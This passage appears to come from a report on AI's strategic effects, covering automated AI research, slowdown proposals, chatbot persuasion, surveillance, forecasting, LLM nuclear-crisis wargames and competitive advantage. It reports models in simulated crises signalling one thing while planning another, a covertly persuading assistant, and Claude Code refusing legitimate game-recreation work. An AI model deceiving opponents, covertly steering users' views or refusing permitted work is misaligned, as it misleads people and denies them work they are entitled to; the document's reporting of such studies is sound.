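Progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, A keeps doubling at a constant rate. If β is greater, each doubling takes longer than the last.

The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone have taken to double training efficiency. Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand.

| λ − β | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
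|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −13% | 16 months | 7.6 years |
| 0 | None | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 0.2 | +15% | 39 days | 2.2 years |
| 0.39 | +31% | 12 days | 1.5 years |

The last row uses 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. With these numbers, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

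These estimates are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central figures for the ratio λ ÷ β range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three fields the 90% interval extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. The value of λ is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers often duplicate each other's work. Computing power grew along with the workforce in the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing power.

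The ratio may be more reliable than either number. If duplication limited λ to 0.7 and the ratio stayed the same, β would be about 0.5 and the difference about 0.2, as in the third row. Progress would still accelerate, but more slowly.

No version of the model can hold for long. In the last row, A's doubling time shrinks so quickly that A would become infinite after about 19 months, which is physically impossible. Economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

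### Would the chips run out?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers on its present computers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. The most serious objection to the model above is that it leaves out the computing power these researchers would need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the strength of this objection depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra computing power.

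Suppose the two are equally important and substitute poorly for each other:

**research output = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ researchers + 1 ÷ computing power)**

The quantities of researchers and chips both start at 1. Multiplying the researchers by a thousand without adding chips raises output from 1 to just under 2, and multiplying them by a million would add almost nothing more. If thinking could substitute well for experiments, for instance by predicting most of their results, there would be no such ceiling.

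The data are inconclusive about which is closer to the truth. They suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Some improvements do help mainly at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings relatively small gains in small models. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI may improve these predictions.

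Training a leading model can also take three months or more, no matter how quickly it is designed. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Data is another limit, and it affects some fields more than others. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, but not the results of a drug trial or recordings of a rival's submarines. Faster AI research would therefore probably strengthen hacking and theorem proving first, and make models' abilities even more uneven than they are today.

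Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. Automation would matter to rivals even without an explosion. If it doubled the leader's pace, a rival six months behind would lack what used to be a year of progress. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fully automated research could let one state outpace the others without an explosion, and that rivals who feared this might sabotage its data centres first.

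### Proposals to slow it down

Some of the people building this capability have asked governments to help restrain it. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI published its figures on how AI is speeding up its research the same weekend, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

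Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would limit how fast the feedback loop could run. If a "much stronger" model meant one doubling in the table, a 60-day wait would lengthen today's 4.5 months by less than half. By the tenth doubling in the fastest case, the wait would be five times as long as the work itself.

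OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on November 30. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Pachocki suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that every developer can calculate.

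Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. Such a limit could therefore fail to restrain the most strategically significant abilities.

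David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit, because large companies can afford evaluators and delays that might ruin a smaller competitor. Chan and colleagues, who favour regulation, also warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. The effect depends largely on who has to comply, since rules that apply only to the most advanced models would first burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

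Enforcing the rules would be harder than drafting them. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not properly cover AI that companies use internally for research or do not specify what companies must report. Anthropic supports a pause only if other leading developers also stop and everyone can verify it, and concedes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

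Another difficulty is that when a company restricts one model, the computing power can move to others. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Its researchers' use of computing power for Astra fell by 59% in a week in the training OpenAI tracked. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

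## Persuading, watching and predicting people

Dafoe's 2018 list also included persuading people, monitoring them and predicting what they will do. These abilities are harder to measure than hacking, because no program can instantly check whether a voter has changed her mind or a rival government is bluffing.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Persuasion here means changing what people think or do by communicating with them. A state could use it to swing a rival's election, weaken support for a war or split an alliance. A company could use it on customers and regulators. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence.

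*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to have text conversations with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for one side, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

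A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

The study covered 707 issues and compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
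| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The number of factual claims the model made in a conversation mattered more than whether it tailored its arguments to each person, and each extra claim added about 0.3 points. The last row is surprising because many people feared that AI would persuade through such tailoring.

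More persuasive models were less accurate. In the researchers' checks, 81% of all claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining every method would shift opinion by 16 points and that 30% of its claims would be wrong. But the errors don't seem to make models more persuasive. One model that was told to make up information made more false claims but changed no more minds.

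A lead in this ability would probably not last long. Picking the best reply raised a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That matched the older GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures, and arguing from facts won the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A foreign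 state might therefore find it easier to get angry people to protest than to make contented people angry, although signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than joining a protest.

### Few people ask to be persuaded

All these participants were paid to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

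The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote, the conversation would produce a swing of 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion a swing of 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The assistant found a chance to raise the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

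The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so a heated election should be harder to influence. But they also gave the assistant restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. A company that controlled its own model could give it less restrained instructions and train it to persuade, at a greater risk of discovery.

A simple product shows how much depends on reach:

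**swing in the electorate = share of voters reached × swing among those reached**

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of them had received a full persuasive conversation and moved by 21 points, the national swing would have been 1.7 points. That could decide a close race, but the estimate is generous because most people ask chatbots for facts, such as the date of the election. Velez and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September asked for advice on how to vote.

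### Elections and covert campaigns in 2026

Campaigns used AI heavily in the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that researchers and journalists had identified more than 200 commercials made with AI by late October. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that campaigns gained little from using AI. James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), won his Senate race in Texas. His win is only weak evidence that the deepfakes had little effect, since he might have won by more without them.

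The most widely seen foreign attempt also targeted Talarico. On October 20 a video falsely accusing him of misconduct drew more than 850,000 views in a day before the social network X suspended the account. Researchers traced the video to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the next morning, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. No reliable source had yet rebutted the story, so the tools had little else to draw on. A false answer from a chatbot can be more convincing than a stranger's post, and it reaches people when they are looking for information.

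Other operations also tried to use someone else's audience. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and offered almost 100 fabricated stories to small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts promoting a supposed institute of experts based in Israel. Fortune (2026) found that its website listed scholars who had died before the institute was founded. Cyber Security News reported that OpenAI judged the campaign's audience to be limited.

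AI has made it cheap to write the stories and invent fake authors for them, but getting people's attention is as hard as before. These are also only the cases that investigators caught, and a campaign that worked well might look like ordinary public opinion.

### Facial recognition and protest

Surveillance means collecting and analysing information about people, often without their consent. Its most direct strategic effect is at home, where it can help a government stay in power. It can also expose foreign spies and reveal a rival's plans.

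The best evidence on the first of these is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 news reports of local unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble buy more cameras. The economists addressed this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. In areas that had invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

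The contracts also helped the suppliers, which produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning one, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, contrary to the old hope that stifling their people would make autocracies fall behind in technology.

This evidence is limited because the economists counted unrest from news reports, and a government that suppresses protest may suppress reporting too. The data also end before November 2022, when crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions despite years of spending on cameras. Police later traced some of the protesters. Facial recognition may be less useful for stopping a sudden mass protest than for punishing people afterwards and discouraging the next one.

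### Reading messages and inferring secrets

Cameras record where people go, and language models can read what people write, which used to need many analysts. In 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, using a collection of about 100 billion words. Officers would be able to ask it questions about the people they were monitoring. Nobody has published figures on how often its answers are right, and a wrong answer could lead to an arrest or an air strike.

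The evidence on public writing is better. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer details such as their home town, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues matched accounts that belonged to the same person. Their system found up to 68% of the matches, with nine in ten of its answers correct, while the best older method found almost none. A spy agency could use the same approach to find out which anonymous critic works in a ministry.

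Pruet and colleagues ask how far such inference could go, and distinguish two kinds of secret. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what a cabinet said when discussing its war plans. In the extreme case, they suggest, an AI might reconstruct much of that discussion from public information alone. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world or mathematics, which anyone clever enough can discover independently. For example, British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, and kept it secret for years before academics discovered it too.

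Guesses about what a government is discussing or planning look more error-prone at present than inferences about a person from their writing. An AI can test a mathematical idea, as it did with the attack on HAWK, but it cannot test a guess about a cabinet meeting. Someone's writing contains many clues to their home town, whereas ministers may not have decided what they will do. An agency that acted on a plausible but wrong guess could be worse off than one that recognised it had no reliable information.

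### Lie detection

A reliable lie detector would transform interrogation, the vetting of officials and the checking of arms treaties. The evidence that AI can provide one is poor. People do little better than chance, with an average accuracy of 54% in a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo. Markowitz and Levine (2025) used AI models to classify recorded statements as truths or lies. In one comparison, the models labelled most statements as lies, so they were right about 86% of the lies but only 20% of the truths, which averages to 53%.

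iBorderCtrl, a European Union project, tried to spot lying travellers from tiny facial movements. It was right about three quarters of the time in an early test on 32 people, and its developers hoped for 85%. Even that would be of little use at a border. If 100 travellers in 100,000 are lying about something serious, a detector that is 85% accurate catches 85 of them and wrongly flags 14,985 honest people. Only one flagged traveller in 177 is a liar.

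The training data is also a problem. In laboratory studies, volunteers lie because a researcher has told them to, and they have little to lose. Nobody has a large collection of recordings of spies and diplomats in which every lie is reliably labelled.

### Forecasting

Forecasting means giving probabilities for future events. A government that forecast better than its rivals would know sooner which threats to take seriously, and a company that did so could profit in financial markets.

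Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on events that have not happened yet, so they cannot have memorised the answers. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081 (lower is better). The superforecasters had answered only an early set of questions, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for question difficulty. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that pace they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, though the 95% interval ran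 from December 2025 to January 2028.

Tournament results were similar. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus.

Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI could already forecast world events about as accurately as experts, but the two studies they cite support a weaker claim. In one, a system came close to the average of a crowd of forecasters, and in the other, models beat the crowd but were still clearly less accurate than superforecasters. These results predate the much stronger models released later in 2026, so it would be unsurprising if AI now matched experts.

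Parity in forecasting tournaments would have less strategic effect than it might seem, because tournament questions have a clear answer by a set date and someone has already thought to ask them. Many of the worst intelligence failures happened because nobody asked the right question. A rival can also change its plans once it suspects someone has predicted them.

### Seeing one step further

Planning uses forecasts to choose a series of actions. A numerical example shows how the traps that Pruet and colleagues describe could catch an opponent who looks almost as far ahead as the planner.

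Suppose an army leaves a supply depot lightly guarded. Its opponent scores 0 if it stays put. If it advances, it gains 2 points for each of the first three steps: seizing the depot, taking the road beyond it and capturing the supplies. The next two steps, moving troops forward to hold the ground, don't change its score. At the sixth step, the first army destroys the only bridge behind the opponent's troops, and the opponent loses 20 points.

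| Steps the opponent can see | Result it expects | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | Advance |
| 3 | +6 | Advance |
| 5 | +6 | Advance |
| 6 | −14 | Stay put |

Extra computing power can have uneven effects. Suppose an opponent must see six steps ahead to escape a trap, so seeing five steps ahead is no better than seeing one. If there are ten possible moves at each step, a planner that checks everything must examine 100,000 sequences to see five steps ahead and a million to see six. An opponent that can already see five steps ahead would stay trapped with five times as much computing power but escape with ten times as much.

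A trap can be worth setting even if it will probably fail. Suppose the army gains 14 if the opponent advances, and loses 2 by leaving the depot exposed if the opponent does not. The trap is then worth setting if its chance of success is more than 2 in 16, or 12.5%. Pruet and colleagues add that AI could reduce the resources needed to design such traps, so the traps might become common even between states that do not want a war.

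The argument is clearest for games like chess, where both sides see the whole board. In war, each step depends on a forecast. If each of the six forecasts has an 80% chance of being right, the whole sequence goes to plan only 26% of the time. That is enough to justify a trap that loses the army 2 points if it fails, but one that would lose 10 points needs a 42% chance of success. Beyond some depth, better forecasts help more than extra computing power. The opponent can also escape the trap without seeing it, by following an old rule such as always guarding the bridge behind you.

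No public evidence shows an AI out-planning a real general staff. The closest case is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and betray each other. In 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It combined planning with persuasion, but on a fixed board where every player could see every army.

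### Crises played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of a language model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five models they tested tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tried the same idea with newer models, setting GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about their opponents' credibility and sometimes signalled one thing while planning another. At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered.

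These figures would be a very bad forecast of what governments will do, because real governments have faced many nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. The models had nothing to lose, while a real leader has to deal with allies, generals who object and the fear of dying. The models had also learned from histories, novels and strategy papers, which focus on crises that got worse, and the researchers gave them a list of options that included nuclear strikes.

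In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but the models' willingness to use force varied with the model and the instructions. When models played a whole team, the members agreed with each other too readily, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A ministry that used such a simulation to predict how a particular foreign leader would react could be badly misled.

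The experiments are more informative about AI advisers. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a crisis had no fixed end, but became far more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline. Real crises often have deadlines, and an official who had tested the model only in open-ended exercises would not have seen this change.

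## Which capabilities give a company a lasting advantage

Companies build most of the abilities described so far and sell many of them to anyone who pays. A firm that buys one may work much faster but gain no advantage over competitors that have bought it too. Management scholars have a standard test of whether an asset will keep a company ahead. The test comes from the resource-based theory of the firm, which explains a company's success more by what it owns and can do than by its industry.

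Jay Barney, in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991), listed four indicators: whether the asset is valuable, whether it is rare, how easily competitors can imitate it, and whether they can substitute something else. Later textbooks treat a substitute as a kind of imitation and ask instead whether the company has the organisation to use the asset well. For a company that does, Oregon State University's *VRIO Analysis* gives these results:

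| Valuable? | Rare? | Hard to imitate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Disadvantage |
| Yes | No | – | Parity with competitors |
| Yes | Yes | No | Temporary advantage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasting advantage |

Any airline can buy the same aircraft as Southwest Airlines. A textbook from the University of Central Florida traces Southwest's advantage to its culture, in which cabin crew entertain the passengers, sometimes by hiding in an overhead locker. A competitor can't reproduce that culture just by telling its staff to be funny.

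### Why AI might fail the test

In 2025 Barney applied the test to AI with the computer scientist David Wingate and Barclay Burns of Utah Valley University. They argue in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* that AI is valuable but neither rare nor hard to imitate, so it will benefit whole markets without giving any one company a lasting advantage. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney gives the example of a firm that asks a chatbot for seven new toothbrush ideas and gets the same seven as competitors who ask the same question.

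The three authors consider what might make a company's AI exclusive, starting with money. Companies with the most chips train the most capable models, but each new model took a huge investment to score only a few percentage points higher on standard benchmarks. That evidence dates from the time of GPT-4 and was never strong, because a model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its errors. METR's time horizons, which have no ceiling, went from about an hour to as much as 27 hours between March 2025 and November 2026. The authors also observed that small models had caught up with older ones ten times their size, and this has held up better. Open-weight models have since kept catching up at hacking within four to ten months, so money gives a company a head start that it has to keep spending to maintain.

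Algorithms spread because researchers publish them, and engineers take their skills with them when they change jobs. Publication has become less reliable, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report on its research showed, but engineers still change jobs.

Wingate, Burns and Barney conclude that companies should look to human creativity, since AI recombines patterns in its training data and cannot go much beyond them. Claude has gone beyond them, since it found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026. If anything, this makes their main conclusion bleaker, because inventiveness is no longer rare once every company can rent it.

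### What competitors cannot buy

The three authors think private data may be a company's best protection, but expect it to weaken as models learn new tasks from fewer examples. The consultancy McKinsey is more optimistic. Its *From AI table stakes to AI advantage* gives the example of Amazon, whose records of what people look at and buy improve its advertising, a business with $68 billion of revenue in 2025. They disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of data. A model trained on thousands of insurance claims needs few more to handle a new insurer's, but even a very capable model can't work out what a particular customer bought yesterday without the shop's records. Amazon's advantage comes from owning the shop, though, and it had these records long before today's AI.

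Some companies also use the same model better than others. If a developer sells a model to everyone on the same day, the copying lag is zero, so a company has exclusive use only until its competitor also learns to use the model well. If the company takes 12 months to do this and its competitor takes 36, the exclusive use lasts two years. Under Barney's test that is a temporary advantage, but a company that always adopts faster could have several such periods in a row.

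McKinsey Quarterly describes a similar pattern in banking. Mobile apps spread between 2018 and 2022 but did not help the leading banks pull further ahead, because any bank can build an app. The gap widened where banks built digital tools and AI into every stage of dealing with a customer. McKinsey sells advice on how to do this, and well-run banks may do well for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence for the argument.

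The case against a lasting advantage also depends on developers selling their best models. A developer could instead keep one for its own research or offer it only to chosen customers. A company that earns its money by selling access would give up revenue by keeping a model to itself. A chosen customer is in a weaker position than the developer, because its advantage ends when the developer signs up another customer.

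### Coding agents

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $100 billion by July. The figure covers everything the two companies sell, so it is an upper limit on what their coding agents earn. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

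Coding agents are probably valuable, since customers pay so much for them. But a software company that subscribes to one only keeps up with its competitors, because they get the same tool. If it doesn't subscribe, it falls behind.

The developers are better placed, because few companies can build a leading model, but they spend heavily to keep that position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. The company expects $451.6 billion of this to come due before the end of 2030, which averages more than $100 billion a year, well above its October revenue run rate of $81 billion. Its losses grew along with its revenue, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*.

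Much of the money goes to companies that own computing infrastructure, which is scarcer than models. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Google also competes with Anthropic directly. Under Barney's test, a leading coding model gives its developer a temporary advantage that must be renewed with every release. Data centres and the power to run them may be a more durable advantage, because a competitor cannot download them.

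### Driverless cars

AI is improving more slowly at driving than at coding, so a lead in driving should last longer. At the rates METR measured, a competitor two doublings behind the leader would need about 7 months to reach the leader's present level in coding and 40 months in driving.

A driverless taxi company also needs permission to operate, which it cannot buy from a model developer. It has to show that its cars are safe, and that takes a great many miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If cars kill people at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company with no deaths so far therefore needs:

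**miles without a death = 3 ÷ human death rate per mile**

American drivers killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars kill no more than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. A fleet of 2,000 would take less than eight months, but a regulator may not allow that many on the road before seeing the evidence they are meant to collect. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can show much sooner that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers.

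Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has built up a safety record for its driverless cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. A new competitor could buy similar cars and sensors but would have to accumulate its own record.

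Regulators can withdraw permission much faster than a company can earn it. On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Because Waymo's cars share their software, one mistake can ground all of them. Waymo has the most durable advantage of the four businesses considered here, but that advantage depends on regulators' continued trust.

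### Drug discovery and customer service

Companies that use AI to discover drugs have had trouble keeping their tools exclusive. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, and did not let other companies use it commercially. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model that September, and MIT researchers released another, free for commercial use, in November.

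The law makes a drug much harder to copy than the model that helped to design it. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and a competitor also has to run its own trials or wait until regulators let it rely on the original ones. In 2023 the Japanese company Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for a psoriasis drug that Nimbus Therapeutics had discovered with software from the company Schrödinger. Other drug companies license the same software, but Nimbus held the patent on the molecule.

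AI can still make that legal protection worth more. Faster design helps a company file before its competitors. Faster trials leave more time to sell the drug under patent, because the patent is already running during the trials. If a drug will earn $1 billion a year, approval six months sooner adds $500 million of protected sales.

AI could erode the advantage a company gets from well-trained customer service staff. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,179 support staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Staff with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled improved by 34%, while the best barely changed. The assistant had in effect spread the best workers' methods to everyone else. A software vendor that served several competing companies could spread those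 methods between them in the same way, and well-trained staff would no longer be rare.

The payment company Klarna built a customer service assistant with OpenAI, using a model that any other company could also buy. Klarna said in 2024 that the assistant handled two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 people. A year later the company was hiring people again, because its chief executive thought that cutting costs had lowered quality.

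The effects on the whole industry are visible but modest. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found 5.3% fewer call centre workers worldwide than at the peak in December 2023 (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, October 2026). The fall began in rich countries as chatbots spread. But in the Philippines, the industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). If costs fall for every company together, competition will push them to pass most of the saving on to customers.

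### When anyone can copy software

In the autumn of 2026, AI began to undo advantages that companies already had. Software is expensive to write, and its makers usually publish only the finished program, which people can't easily read. Decompiling turns the finished program back into something like its source code, and volunteers who did this for video games used to need years for each one. On October 15, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because people with AI could now do the work trivially and the community had broken down, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

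Another method is the clean-room copy, in which programmers never see the original code and work only from public specifications and from watching what the program does. Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to make free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. The model had been out for just over two weeks when Guadamuz (2026) wrote about the case in *Recreating Adobe*. Nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote, or whether the process was as clean as Thomas says. He calls the programs "super early alpha", and they match the originals only in part, according to Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026). Thomas's company, ArtCraft, has since added versions of office and engineering design programs.

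ArtCraft gains little lasting advantage. Its licences let anyone use and change the code, and a competitor with the same subscription could copy Adobe again. Similarly, in the 1980s Compaq made a clean-room copy of the basic software in IBM's personal computer and sold compatible machines. Within two years, Phoenix was selling such a copy to any manufacturer. IBM lost control of the market, and Compaq soon had dozens of competitors. Microsoft and Intel did best, because every manufacturer needed their products. Their nearest equivalents today are the companies that supply models and computing power.

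Copying also makes it harder to recover the cost of an original. Suppose a studio spends $1 million on a game that will earn $100,000 a month, so it breaks even after ten months. When a competitor took two years to write a copy by hand, the studio had more than a year of profit before the copy appeared, but a copy that takes a month can come out before the original if the studio has shown a demo. The studio Alliance Arts cancelled its public demo for this reason (Parreno, *A Game Studio Has Cancelled Their Steam Demo*, 2026). Digital Sun replaced a large public test with a small, closely managed one, according to Games Jobs Direct's *ReVamp Developer Digital Sun Restricts Playtest Over AI Cloning Fears* (2026).

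Adobe still has advantages that a copy of its programs would not have, such as a trusted name and millions of people trained to use its software. In April, before the copies appeared, Adobe was building an assistant to work inside chatbots, starting with Claude, according to Axios' *Adobe brings agentic AI to Firefly, with Claude next* (2026). Adobe would then reach some of its customers through Anthropic, whose model helped to copy Adobe's products.

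Model developers can try to stop the copying. In late October Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began refusing to recreate existing games. The owner of an affected business, which makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games, said Anthropic's support bot told him there were no exceptions (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*). Anthropic did not announce the limits beforehand but later confirmed them, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. People who want to copy software can switch to open-weight models, so such rules may mostly inconvenience customers with legitimate work.

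### When company and country want different things

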